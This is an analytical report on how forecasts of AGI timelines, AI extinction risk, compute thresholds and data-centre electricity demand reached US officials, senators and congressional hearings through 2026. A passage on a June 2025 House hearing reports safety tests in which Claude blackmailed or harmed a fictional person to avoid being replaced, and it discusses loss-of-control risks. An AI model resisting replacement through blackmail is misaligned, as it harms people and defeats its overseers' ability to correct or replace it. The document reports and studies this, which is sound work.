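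A fixed threshold can therefore cover a model and miss its stronger successor. Epoch AI lists GPT-4.5 at 6.4 × 10^25 operations, which would put both it and GPT-5 below the American threshold of 10^26. But that estimate comes from test scores, and given the usual error of a factor of 2.2, GPT-4.5 could have used 1.4 × 10^26. Outsiders can't tell which side of the threshold either model falls on.

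Divyansh Kaushik, then at the Federation of American Scientists, warned Henshall in 2023 that a threshold might encourage companies to build equally good models with less compute. Heim and Koessler give the usual answer, that companies evading the rule this way would generally end up with less capable models. GPT-5 weakens that answer, even though OpenAI had commercial reasons for what it did and there is no sign that it was avoiding a law. Heim and Koessler also recommended counting only the main training run, partly because fine-tuning usually added only about 1% and, leaving aside one small robotics model, at most about 14% in the cases they knew of. Reinforcement learning has since become a much larger part of training, and SB 53's drafters were wise to include it.

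In June 2026 Trump signed an order that dropped compute as the test. Agencies would instead use a classified benchmark of hacking ability to decide which models to designate as "covered frontier models", and companies could take part voluntarily (DLA Piper, 2026). Tests of ability measure the danger more directly than compute does, but they can't be run until there is a model to test, while a developer can calculate compute before training starts.

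### From compute to gigawatts

Electricity demand grows more slowly than compute because newer chips do more arithmetic per watt. Epoch AI found that each year the performance of leading AI supercomputers grew 2.5-fold while their power needs doubled. If that continues, the largest one in 2030 will need 9 gigawatts (GW), about the output of nine large nuclear reactors. That is five doublings from about 0.3 GW in 2025. If only three of them happen, the 2030 figure falls to about 2 GW, which makes a large difference to someone deciding whether to build a power station.

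Biden signed an order on AI infrastructure on 14 January 2025, six days before leaving office. He told the defence and energy departments to find federal land where companies could build gigawatt-scale data centres, which he wanted running by the end of 2027. The companies had to pay for the data centres and supply enough clean power to match their electricity use. The order defined a "frontier" data centre by whether it could produce a model near the state of the art at the time, rather than by a fixed threshold.

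One of the forecasts officials could work from was a study of data-centre energy use that Congress had requested. The Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, which did not stand to gain from a high figure, published it in December 2024. The researchers found that American data centres used 176 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2023, or 4.4% of the national total, and projected that they would use 325 to 580 by 2028, which means growth of 13% to 27% a year.

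In September 2024, after a meeting at the White House, OpenAI gave officials a document arguing for data centres of 5 GW each. The company wanted permits, land and power. The government study could show that the country would need more electricity, but only the companies could tell officials how large a single site had to be. The order's gigawatt scale and 2027 deadline look more like the companies' plans than the study's projection, although OpenAI had not been pressing for the order's clean-energy conditions.

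Trump revoked that order on 23 July 2025 and offered faster permits to data centres that needed more than 100 megawatts of new power. The offer gives developers a reason to make their projects sound bigger, whereas the compute laws impose duties on developers above their thresholds.

Two weeks earlier the Energy Department had published a study that assumed data centres would add 50 GW of demand by 2030. Anthropic had asked for the same amount of power by 2027, but the department's number was a midpoint of projections by the Berkeley laboratory and the electricity industry's research institute. Officials warned that blackouts could become 100 times as frequent if old plants closed on schedule, and used the study to argue for keeping them open. In May the department had already stopped the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan from closing, days before its planned shutdown and against the wishes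 of the utility that owned it. The study was therefore used symbolically, to support a policy that already existed. It helped the coal industry, and electricity customers paid the cost of running the plant.

### When a forecast sets the price

The most direct use of a forecast was in an electricity auction. PJM, which runs the grid for 13 states and Washington, DC, pays power plants in advance to be available when demand peaks. It buys more when it forecasts a higher peak, which raises the price paid to existing plants. In the July 2024 auction, the price for most of the region rose from about $29 to $270 per megawatt per day. PJM's independent market monitor later attributed $9.3 billion of the $14.7 billion total to data centres, including some that did not exist yet. Households started paying the higher price in June 2025, and the money went to the owners of existing plants.

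In January 2025 PJM forecast that its summer peak would rise by 32 GW between 2024 and 2030, with about 30 GW coming from data centres. PJM did not need a view on AGI, or on AI at all, to make this forecast. It builds its forecasts largely from what utilities report, and utilities get their numbers from developers who may ask several utilities for power before choosing one site.

Data centre developers had asked American Electric Power's Ohio utility for about 30 GW of power. In July 2025 state regulators approved a rule that made new data centres pay for at least 85% of the power they had signed up for, even if they used less. Requests then fell to about 13 GW. Some of the missing projects may have been real and moved to other states, but developers had plainly requested more power than they were prepared to pay for.

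Regulators in Georgia accepted more of the risk that demand would fall short. In December 2025 they let Georgia Power add about 10 GW of capacity, mostly for data centres, after their own staff warned that the company might build for customers who never arrived. The utility produced the demand forecast and earns a regulated profit on what it builds. If the forecast is too high, its customers will pay for idle plants unless the contracts with data centres cover the cost.

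By 2026 electricity bills had become a political problem in the states that PJM serves. On 16 January the White House and a bipartisan group of governors urged PJM to hold an emergency auction for about $15 billion of new power plants, with 15-year contracts paid for by data centres. PJM's forecasts most affect what it buys over the next few years, but payments to a plant that opened in 2030 under one of those contracts would continue into 2045.

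## Did officials use expert surveys, or the numbers of company chiefs?

Officials can't yet check predictions of when AGI will arrive, or of how likely AI is to wipe out humanity, the way the grid operator PJM can check its forecast of peak demand each summer. They have to rely on other people's estimates. Researchers survey hundreds or thousands of people, while company chiefs and famous scientists give their own estimates, usually in interviews. In the clearest recent cases of senators quoting odds of catastrophe, the number was one famous man's estimate.

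### What the researchers answered

AI Impacts surveyed published machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers the 2023 survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. AI Impacts asked them when there would be "high-level machine intelligence", meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than people. The combined answers gave a 50% chance of this by 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey.

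The group collected its next survey responses in December 2024 but published them only in September 2026. The 50% date had moved again, to 2042. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), on the Hungarian business site Portfolio, AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It got 2,052 replies, about 10%, and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake.

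Nine in ten researchers did not reply, and those who fear AI may have been more likely to answer. AI Impacts checked the 2023 wave for this and found that most groups of researchers had responded at similar rates, though it couldn't know the opinions of people who never replied. The authors also think that the 2024 sample has too few people from the leading AI companies, which now publish less at the venues surveyed. The researchers who know the newest models best are therefore probably the ones the survey reached least.

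The wording of the question matters even more than the sample. In the AI Impacts survey, the 50% date for machines doing every task better and more cheaply than people was 2042, but the date for machines being able to fully automate every occupation was 2098, 56 years later. Machines that could do every task could presumably do every job, so it is hard to see how both dates can be right, and the authors don't know why the gap is so large. It was 69 years in the 2023 wave. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of the field's methods, also raises this problem.

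Each researcher received one of three versions of a question about the chance of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version covered future AI advances in general, another covered humans being unable to control advanced AI, and the third covered the next 100 years. In December 2024 the median answer to the general version was 10%, up from 5% a year earlier, and the mean was 18.3%. Across the three versions, 51% of respondents put the chance at 10% or more, and 26% put it at 25% or more.

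Portfolio also mentions a separate study that asked more than 4,000 AI researchers an open question about their main concern, and only 3% named existential risk. A person can think a disaster has a one-in-ten chance and still worry more about something else. Respondents to the AI Impacts survey were also split evenly over which pace of progress in the next five years would make them most optimistic, with 34% choosing a faster pace, 34% a slower one and 29% the current one.

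### Specialists against proven forecasters

Knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at predicting it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies how well people predict, therefore compared specialists with "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate predictions about world events. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes the institute's Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which ran from June to October 2022. The 89 specialists and 80 superforecasters worked through four stages of forecasting and argument, and were rewarded for accuracy and for written reasons that helped others to be accurate.

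The two groups still disagreed widely when the institute published the results in 2023. The median AI specialist put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%.

The institute then picked a smaller group of 22 people because they disagreed about AI. In *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, the concerned side, all specialists, put the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics, mostly superforecasters, put it at 0.12%. The two sides looked together for questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds, but neither moved far towards the other during the study.

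The institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* checked 38 of the tournament's questions that had resolved by mid-2025 and found the two groups about equally accurate overall. Their records therefore give officials no good reason to prefer either estimate, 3% or 0.38%.

### The panel that puts AGI at 2050

Since June 2025 the institute has surveyed a standing group, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, about once a month. Its members include AI scientists, economists, people from industry and superforecasters. The institute also surveys members of the public. Respondents spent a median of 44 minutes on each of the first three surveys, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

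In its survey of 20 April to 11 May 2026, the institute asked about AGI, which it defined strictly. The system must be on sale and beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. It must also cost no more than five times as much to run as the equivalent human labour.

The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the median expert's forecast for the arrival of AGI as 2050 and the median superforecaster's as 2047. Both years are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median member of each group thought 80% likely. On the same condition, the experts gave a 25% chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065.

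The 2050 median is the date by which AGI has a 50% chance of arriving if it comes at all. Multiplying that 50% by the 80% chance of AGI this century gives an overall chance of 40% by 2050. The same calculation gives 20% by 2039 and 60% by 2065, so the overall chance passes 50% in about 2057. These figures are rough, because medians from separate questions don't strictly multiply. "Experts expect AGI in 2050" is therefore too early as a summary of the panel's median, and it misleads anyone planning a power station because it leaves out the 20% chance of AGI by 2039.

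The panelists were predicting when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists, which is not strictly a prediction of AGI itself. A forecaster may answer such a question differently from one that asks directly about AGI. After critics objected to how the institute had reported an earlier question of this type, it reworded the report and *Introducing LEAP*, its post on the panel.

Most of the gap between the panel and *AI 2027* must come from real disagreement about how fast AI will improve, rather than from their definitions. Kokotajlo's AGI has to match top human experts, which is, if anything, a higher standard of skill than the panel's, and in January 2026 his median for it was December 2030. The panel's rules on price and availability might add a year or two to its forecast, but the remaining gap is two decades.

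### Whose numbers senators repeated

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. The next day Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, discussed the resignation on the television programme *The View*. He recalled asking Elon Musk on his podcast for the odds that AI destroys humanity. According to IBTimes Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026), Cruz said that Musk answered "10-20%" and that his own reaction was "holy crap."

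Cruz placed the conversation in the previous year. TMZ's *Ted Cruz Says Elon Musk Told Him A.I. Has 10% to 20%* (2026) puts it in January and reports that Musk thought the annihilation might come within five to ten years. Cruz's date is more likely, since Musk was already giving these odds in March 2025, according to IBTimes UK's *'Humans Won't Be in Charge in 10 Years'* (2026).

If so, Cruz's record in between is informative. In the summer of 2025 he led the Senate's attempt to stop states from regulating AI for ten years. He may have been alarmed by Musk's number but thought state laws were the wrong remedy, or he may have been more impressed by it in hindsight, once Coxon was in the news. Either way, hearing it didn't lead him to advocate restraint that year. By September 2026 he was working on legislation to put guardrails around AI, but by then he had much more to react to than a podcast.

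Senator Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent, cited Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work that led to modern AI, as putting the odds of AI wiping out humanity at 10 to 20%. Kashmir Reader reported the statement, which Sanders made on X. Sanders was already pushing a bill to pause the building of new data centres, so this was symbolic use, with Hinton's odds lending authority to a policy Sanders had already chosen. When Coxon resigned, Sanders cited an opinion poll, not an expert survey, in which Americans favoured banning superintelligence.

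The same 10 to 20% figure came up at a hearing. Citizen Portal's *Expert witness warns unregulated AI could pose catastrophic risk*, which appears to be an automated summary of it, describes a chair asking whether the figure was an exaggeration. The witness replied that the risk was probably "a lot higher than 20%" and cited a paper by his own team. The chair had attributed the figure to some researchers, so listeners could easily have mistaken it for a survey result.

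Three years earlier, senators had discussed the same danger mostly without citing numbers. When Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, launched his AI plans in June 2023, he cited experts who thought the world could be "wholly unrecognizable" in a few years (Miller 2023, *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker*). He named no study. At a hearing that July, Richard Blumenthal spoke of "potentially even human extinction" when he thanked the witnesses, according to *Partial transcript of recent Senate hearing*.

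In December 2023 Schumer held a closed forum on "doomsday scenarios". Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a group that has long warned about superintelligence, submitted a written statement. It described extinction as the most likely result of building smarter-than-human AI before anyone can align it with human goals, but gave no percentage. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a think tank on the sceptical side, cited a 2020 survey on existential risk scenarios in its *Statement to the US Senate AI Insight Forum* (2023), which argued that governments should first understand how such a disaster might happen. Schumer told reporters afterwards that the panelists had been calmer than many of the experts who had spoken out, according to the Washington Examiner's *‘Doomsday’ artificial intelligence*.

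These examples come mainly from press reports and the papers of a few Senate events. A full search of hearing transcripts, and of White House, British and European documents, might well find officials who cited AI Impacts or the panel. Surveys are more likely to appear in government-commissioned reports, such as the International AI Safety Report, than in television interviews. The examples show only that individuals' estimates are easier to find than surveys in senators' public remarks.

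Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, could give officials his dates directly. He testified at the July 2023 hearing, and in March 2025 his company told the White House to expect "powerful AI" as soon as late 2026 or 2027. This is good evidence that officials were exposed to the dates, but not that they repeated or acted on them. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) also reports the 25% estimate of the risk that he had given the outlet a year earlier.

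### Why a famous man's estimate is easier to quote

The odds that Cruz and Sanders quoted were close to what the AI Impacts respondents gave, though not to the panel's.

| Who gave the estimate | What it covers | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Elon Musk | AI destroys humanity | 10–20% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction within three decades | 10–20% |
| AI Impacts respondents, December 2024 | Extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no date | Median 10%, mean 18% |
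| Institute's experts, mid-2026 | AI kills more than 10% of people within five years, by 2100 | Median 5% |
| Institute's superforecasters, mid-2026 | The same | Median 2.4% |

The panel's overall figures come from a Bloomberg article that Insider.gr republished in Greek. They aren't directly comparable with the other figures. Only AI Impacts would count a future in which AI takes control but kills few people, and only the panel would count a plague that killed a billion people and left the rest to recover.

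Cruz could therefore have attributed much the same odds to more than a thousand researchers, so he didn't choose Musk's number because it was higher. He could even have used the 2023 wave, in which between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10% or more.

The companies' dates for AGI may be better known than the panel's because short dates make news. That doesn't explain the odds very well, since Sanders quoted Hinton's estimate even though it covers thirty years. Surveys also get publicity. According to AI Impacts' *FAQ*, the paper on its first survey was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017.

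Company chiefs also have private knowledge, which is a better reason to trust their predicted dates than their odds of extinction. Amodei sees models months before the public does, which should help him predict next year's models, but he can't learn the chance of extinction from an unreleased model. Hinton left Google in 2023 and no longer had such access when Sanders quoted him.

People disagree about whether a financial stake in AI makes a warning less believable. Axios noted that when an Anthropic safety lead backed Coxon and put the odds of extinction within a decade above 10%, many people took it for fear marketing. The statement came weeks before a share sale that could value the company at $2 trillion. Others find a warning more believable when it comes from someone who profits from the product. Musk doesn't fit either view well. In July 2026 he repeated his estimate of 10 to 20%,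 said he saw no way to stop AI, and kept building it.

Another possible explanation, more awkward for the survey researchers, is that their results come as wide ranges with conditions attached. A senator on a talk show can't explain a median that depends on AGI arriving before 2100. But some survey results can be stated briefly, and "half of AI researchers put the risk at 10% or more" is as short as anything Musk said. Individual experts also disagree with one another at least as much as survey panels do. In September 2026 Palisade Research, a nonprofit, published interviews with twelve people who work or had worked at the leading laboratories. As SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* reported, one of them, Geoffrey Irving, put the chance of extinction at about a half, and another, Neel Nanda, at 10% or more. A politician who quotes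 only one person doesn't encounter this disagreement.

The cases are most alike in the choice of messenger. Cruz had put the question to Musk himself, and "he looked at me and said" makes a better story than a response rate. Musk, a businessman close to the Republican Party, was an easy source for a Texas Republican to cite, and a scientist who had quit a technology company was an easy one for Sanders. If the two senators had swapped sources, the odds they quoted would have been the same, but their supporters would have liked the sources less. This fits Boswell's account of symbolic use, since a politician who wants to win over an audience picks an authority the audience already respects.

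Surveys may also reach officials by less visible routes. In the panel's first waves, 119 respondents worked on AI policy at places such as RAND and Brookings, and people in those jobs brief governments as part of their work. The Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago has published a working paper by Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, whose authors include one of the bank's economists and several of the institute's staff. It carries the usual notice that its views aren't the bank's. The paper shows that someone inside a central bank is working on this kind of forecasting, but not that anyone there has used it to set interest rates.

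### Would the surveys have been a better guide?

The panel has underestimated measurable progress. In the survey that began on 20 April 2026, the institute asked experts to forecast the longest software task, on METR's measure, that the best AI would complete with 80% success by the end of the year. The best result at the time was 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected 3.4. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a result of 3.1 hours for an early version of Anthropic's Mythos. In under three weeks, the best result had risen by more than four-fifths of the increase that the median expert expected over eight months.

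Private knowledge did matter here, because Anthropic already had the model when the panelists were guessing a score that someone would soon publish.

Forecasters in the 2022 tournament also underestimated how fast AI would progress. The median specialist expected AI to reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached it in July 2025.

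The superforecasters seem to have learned from this. In 2022 they were more sceptical than the experts, but by spring 2026 they gave earlier dates for AGI and for the first AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success (2028, against the experts' 2030). Among respondents who had also answered the first survey nine months earlier, the superforecasters had raised their estimate of AI's importance by 2040 about twice as much as the experts had.

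Defenders of the panel usually argue that benchmark progress isn't AGI. METR's tasks are mostly in software, while the panel's definition covers every mainly non-physical occupation, including law, management and teaching, and the parts of those jobs that are hard to test. A forecaster could be badly wrong about the scores and still be right about 2050, if it takes long enough to get from high scores to AI that can replace a professional.

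That is a fair defence of the panel's year, but if the scores are weak evidence of when AGI will arrive, the panel's record of forecasting them, good or bad, is no reason to trust that year. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* makes the wider point that nobody, expert or otherwise, has a track record of forecasting AGI itself.

Surveys are also slower than asking a company chief. Musk answered Cruz within seconds, but the AI Impacts answers were 21 months old when the group published them. Respondents gave those answers in December 2024, before GPT-5 was released or Mythos was publicly known.

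The panel did produce one result that bears directly on policy, an estimate of how the risk of AI catastrophe changes with the speed of AI progress, which a single person's odds leave out. In a survey from May and June 2026, reported in the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 2% if AI progressed slowly until 2030, and at 10% if it progressed rapidly until it could match or beat the best people at mental and physical work. Optimists and pessimists agreed that speed raises the risk because it leaves less time to adapt.

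These answers don't show whether a government could choose the slower world, or what it would have to give up to try. But they do concern what Cruz and Sanders were being asked to legislate about. The "ten to twenty per cent" figure is alarming, but it doesn't show how the risk would change if Congress acted.

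## How did forecasts reach members of Congress before 2026, and what did they do with them?

On 25 July 2023 Dario Amodei told a Senate subcommittee that if AI kept improving at its recent pace, systems two or three years away might help many more people carry out large-scale biological attacks. Yoshua Bengio, one of the most cited researchers in the field, told the same hearing that he used to think human-level AI was decades or even centuries away, but now thought it could arrive within two decades, and possibly within a few years.

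Most forecasts that reached Congress before 2026 came from witnesses who gave a date in person, on their own authority, so senators did not have to read anything. Dario Amodei's forecast in July 2023 was at least specific enough to check. In May 2025, Anthropic tightened the safeguards on a new model because it could no longer rule out that the model would help amateurs make biological weapons. This was a precaution and did not confirm the forecast, and Anthropic was judging its own CEO's prediction.

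Senators sometimes misunderstood what a forecaster meant. At a hearing in May 2023, subcommittee chair Richard Blumenthal read out an old remark by OpenAI's Sam Altman that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. Blumenthal suggested that Altman may have been thinking of jobs, which Blumenthal called his biggest long-term nightmare.

### What the senators wrote down

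That autumn Chuck Schumer and three other senators, who called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group, held nine closed forums with more than 150 experts, including Musk, Altman, Bengio and Anthropic's Jack Clark. They published their conclusions on 15 May 2024 (Miller, Lennett and Hendrix, 2024, *US Senate AI Working Group Releases Policy Roadmap*). They cited no surveys or AGI forecasts and gave no date for AGI. Their most prominent number was $32 billion a year for non-defence AI innovation, a figure from an earlier national commission.

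They asked Senate committees to do the forecasting on AGI. They noted that nobody agreed on a definition, and encouraged the committees to write a better one, "characterize both the likelihood of AGI development and the magnitude of the risks", and base a policy on the results. This order was sensible, but they set no deadline and didn't assign the work to a particular committee.

In *The Schumer Report on AI (RTFB)*, Zvi Mowshowitz found that the 31-page report used the words "existential" and "catastrophic" once each, both in the appendix, and mentioned AGI only in the section on national security. He suspected that at least one of its writers cared about the danger and that others were too sceptical to let it be stated plainly. For instance, the senators listed the forum on "doomsday scenarios" as "Safeguarding Against AI Risks".

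Malo Bourgon, who attended that forum, argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that general AI systems were a different kind of problem and that the playbook of the last fifty years would not work. But the senators had also invited Andrew Ng and Martin Casado, who thought such fears were badly overblown. In their summary, the senators wrote that the participants "varied substantially in their level of concern" and mostly agreed on the need for more research. Because the panel was chosen for balance, the summary probably could not have included a numerical estimate.

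### Advocates and war games

The Center for AI Policy, a small Washington group that lobbied for safety laws, published a digest of *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, the day the scenario came out. The digest, *AI Expert Predictions for 2027* (2025), reduced the story to four steps, from agents that bungle tasks to agents that make research breakthroughs faster and more cheaply than people. A crisis follows in which governments must decide whether to pause, press on or attack a rival.

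The digest left out both endings and the deal with China, and it didn't mention that the authors' median dates were later than 2027. The Center did tell readers that the authors were uncertain, in the first half of a sentence that continued "but look at the news".

The Center then turned to its own proposal for national security audits of the most advanced AI systems, which it had already sent to the White House for the AI Action Plan. It argued that the United States should act "whether superintelligent AI systems emerge in one year or ten". If so, the case for audits did not depend on the scenario, and the Center was using the scenario to draw attention to an existing proposal.

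On the same page, the Center advertised its article on METR with the claim that AI's ability to complete tasks alone was "accelerating rapidly". METR had reported in March 2025 that AI's time horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. A congressional aide who read only the blurb would correctly learn that the ability was growing, but not how fast or what the limits of the measure were. The number of aides who read it is unknown. By May, the Center's director was asking donors for money to keep it open.

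The AI Futures Project deliberately left advocacy to others. When a reader of its blog asked whom the group was trying to reach, Kokotajlo replied that the top priority was being correct, the second was explaining the ideas to a wide audience, and targeting powerful groups was "maybe third priority". The group did talk to people in government and to partisans on both sides. Another reader told him that someone who expected disaster within a few years would not behave this way, and that he should form a political action committee. Kokotajlo answered that he was skilled at prediction and that other people would be better at advocacy.

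His position is defensible, since a forecaster who lobbies gives officials a reason to distrust the forecast. But it meant that until he testified in 2026, the people who brought *AI 2027* to Congress chose which parts to present.

Forecasts also reach Congress through war games, but this route is poorly documented because organisers seldom publish the names of the staff who play. In April 2023, members of the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party spent an evening playing out an invasion of Taiwan in a game run by CNAS. The AI Futures Project's tabletop exercises work similarly, with an organiser deciding the results of the players' moves.

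A game presents a forecast as part of its rules. For example, the organiser might announce on the third turn that AI has made research ten times as fast. A Senate aide playing the president may discover that no agency is responsible for responding, then go back to work and ask why. That would be conceptual use, and possibly valuable. But the aide has seen no evidence for the tenfold figure, and will probably remember the crisis more vividly than the assumption that produced it.

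### A hundred minutes on China

The fullest public discussion of AGI in Congress before 2026 took place on 25 June 2025, at a hearing of the same House committee. The hearing was meant to be about rivalry with China, and its official transcript is titled *Algorithms and Authoritarians: Why U.S. AI Must Lead* (House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party, 2025). The forecasts came from the witnesses, and nobody named a published scenario or survey aloud.

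Clark, who runs policy at Anthropic, told the committee that "powerful AI", which he likened to a country of geniuses in a data centre, "could be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027". His company had given the White House the same date in March. He repeated it whenever he could. It was why he wanted a federal law soon and standard safety tests within a year. It was also why he told Seth Moulton, a Massachusetts Democrat, that states should keep the option of acting if Congress did not.

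He was less consistent about what would follow. When Jill Tokuda, a Hawaii Democrat, asked whether AI companies should help pay for the disruption they caused, Clark said that if Anthropic was right about powerful systems, Congress would need to be ready for that conversation "in 3 or 4 years or so". By his own forecast, the country of geniuses would by then have been at work for one and a half to two and a half years. Clark may have meant that the social effects would take time to appear. Still, the short date supported things Anthropic wanted soon, such as chip controls and electricity, and Clark did not apply it when the subject was what Anthropic might owe.

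Mark Beall, of the advocacy group AI Policy Network, gave no date, but said Washington was hearing of a "San Francisco consensus" that very advanced AI might arrive sooner than anyone was prepared for. His main contribution was to distinguish two races. In the first, America and China were competing for economic and military advantage, and he wanted America to win. The second was the race to superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time" because a system that escaped control would endanger whichever country had built it. He asked for a classified government programme to test for loss of control, and for a narrow dialogue with Beijing if uncontrollable systems seemed close.

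The third witness, Thomas Mahnken, a defence strategist, said it was "difficult, if not impossible" to predict how AI would develop. He worried more that Americans would frighten themselves into going slowly.

Raja Krishnamoorthi of Illinois, the committee's senior Democrat, had opened by playing a clip that he said came from *The Matrix*, showing the last humans fighting an AI army that had broken loose. He defined AGI as AI that meets or exceeds human abilities and can act without human intervention. He said he was working on an AGI Safety Act, which would require AGI to be aligned with human values and to obey the laws that people obey, and he called this "just common sense." No one at the hearing or in the field could have told him how a company would demonstrate that its AGI was aligned with human values.

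Ritchie Torres, a New York Democrat, discussed only the first of Beall's two races, though he used the language of the second. He called for "the fierce urgency of the Manhattan Project" and predicted that the first country to reach superintelligence would probably be the superpower of the century. Clark thought the Manhattan Project analogy was partly wrong, because private companies were building AI, but agreed that the power and the chips should be in America. Torres then turned to energy, saying that China had added more than 400 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2024 against America's 50 or so, and that Congress was about to repeal most tax credits for clean energy. As a Democrat, he would have defended those credits without any forecast of superintelligence.

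Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, said that computer systems used to follow rules that programmers wrote, whereas AI systems in effect write their own and would soon be able to do their own research and development. He asked how America could use that ability while keeping China from having it. He was describing recursive self-improvement, which drives the take-off in *AI 2027*, but he gave no source and could have come across the idea in many places.

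Clark said nobody would want an AI system to design its own successor if it occasionally tries to blackmail people. Moran also asked what line the Chinese must never cross. Beall replied that nobody, not only China, should build an AGI-level system that can build its successors. Moran "absolutely" agreed that this was critical, said it recalled the days when America established itself as a superpower, and concluded, "We have to win this race." He understood the mechanism well but still treated it as part of the contest with China that the hearing was about.

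Tokuda, by contrast, cited Beall's testimony and called superintelligence one of the largest existential threats the country faced. She asked whether a loss of control by any state, "including our own", could create an independent AI actor that the whole world would have to deal with. She had already used most of her five minutes on agency budgets and infrastructure, so she had to ask for written answers.

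Members seemed more unsettled by experiments than by forecast dates. No one asked Clark how he had arrived at late 2026, but Krishnamoorthi and Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, each asked him about tests in which Claude had harmed or blackmailed a fictional person to avoid being replaced. When Clark told Dunn not to worry because companies did this research and published it, Dunn replied, "I am not sure I feel a lot better."

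Dunn had found the blackmail case in Clark's newsletter, and Krishnamoorthi mentioned a story that Clark had told members at an earlier private meeting. Clark also offered Moran a private follow-up on electricity. So Anthropic's forecast could reach the committee in several ways besides testimony, and no outside forecaster testified to dispute it. Beall had once worked at the Pentagon and Mahnken studied strategy, but neither was a professional AI forecaster.

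### The vote that a date might have changed

One forecast, Clark's, bore directly on a decision Congress was making that month. On 22 May 2025 the House had passed Trump's tax and spending bill by 215 votes to 214, with a clause that would stop states from regulating AI for ten years. If Clark was right, powerful AI would exist for more than eight of those years. Amodei made this argument in the New York Times on 5 June, writing that AI could change the world fundamentally within two years and that after ten, all bets were off.

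Moulton told the hearing that he hoped Clark's answer would inform his colleagues' votes. Six days later the Senate removed the clause by 99 votes to 1. The vote is weak evidence that the forecast had an effect, because governors, 40 state attorneys general from both parties, and campaigners for children and musicians were already opposing the clause for reasons that did not depend on AGI arriving by 2027.

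Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a Republican congresswoman from Georgia, came closest to using a forecasting argument in public. She had voted for the bill in May and said afterwards that she had not known about the clause. She opposed it on the grounds that nobody knew what AI would be capable of in ten years. Her argument rested on uncertainty about timing, so it holds whether Clark or his critics are right.

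The members' votes are little evidence of their views on AI, because they followed party lines on a vast tax bill. Moran and the committee's other Republicans voted for the bill in May with the clause and again in July without it, while Torres, Tokuda, Krishnamoorthi and every other Democrat voted against it both times.

On the day of the hearing, Krishnamoorthi and the Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, introduced a ban on federal agencies using Chinese and Russian models. Krishnamoorthi does not appear to have filed his AGI Safety Act by the end of 2025, and neither Moran nor Tokuda seems to have introduced a bill on loss of control after their exchanges.

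In June, before Clark and Beall testified, Torres joined Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and the committee's two leaders in a bill that would have the National Security Agency write a guide to protecting advanced AI from theft. It covered systems that could match human experts at tasks including research and self-improvement, so the idea in Moran's question was already in a draft law, as a capability for the US to protect.

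### "No regrets", and a bill to find out

On 18 September 2025 the Federation of American Scientists brought about 80 people to the Capitol to discuss AGI, with funding from the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on advanced AI. Two Democratic congressmen, Bill Foster and Ted Lieu, attended. Both already wanted Congress to act on AI. Foster, a physicist, was a leading supporter of tracking the location of AI chips, and Lieu had been introducing AI measures since 2023.

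The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial General Intelligence and Global Risks* (2026) reports remarks that participants made on condition of not being quoted by name. The group distrusted predicted dates for AGI. Some warned against basing policy on any single date, since forecasts of AGI had been unreliable throughout the field's history. Others pointed out that expert forecasts of the time remaining had kept getting shorter. Participants also disagreed about what AGI was. One speaker defined it by the labour it would supply, as millions of programmers limited only by computing power, another by its use for deception, and a third as a system that could "automate the process of automation".

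They settled on "no-regrets" actions, which would be worth taking no matter when AGI arrives. The organisers' list included government testing, war games for loss of control, channels for companies to report incidents, and a coordinating centre modelled in part on the National Counterterrorism Center. Supporting these measures didn't require agreement on when AGI would arrive, which probably explains why both Democrats and Republicans could accept them.

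Agreeing to ignore the date of AGI doesn't entirely remove the need for a forecast. A team of 100 government testers is useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2045, but it is probably far too small for 2028, and officials who ignore the date can't tell whether it is big enough.

Eleven days later Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, and Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. The bill would bar companies from releasing a model trained with more than 10^26 operations unless they had put it through an Energy Department testing programme. Violators would face fines of at least $1 million a day. Officials would offer classified testing and measure the likelihood of dangerous incidents, including loss of control. Within a year they would send Congress a plan for permanent rules. They would also prepare options, up to nationalisation, in case superintelligence looked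 likely.

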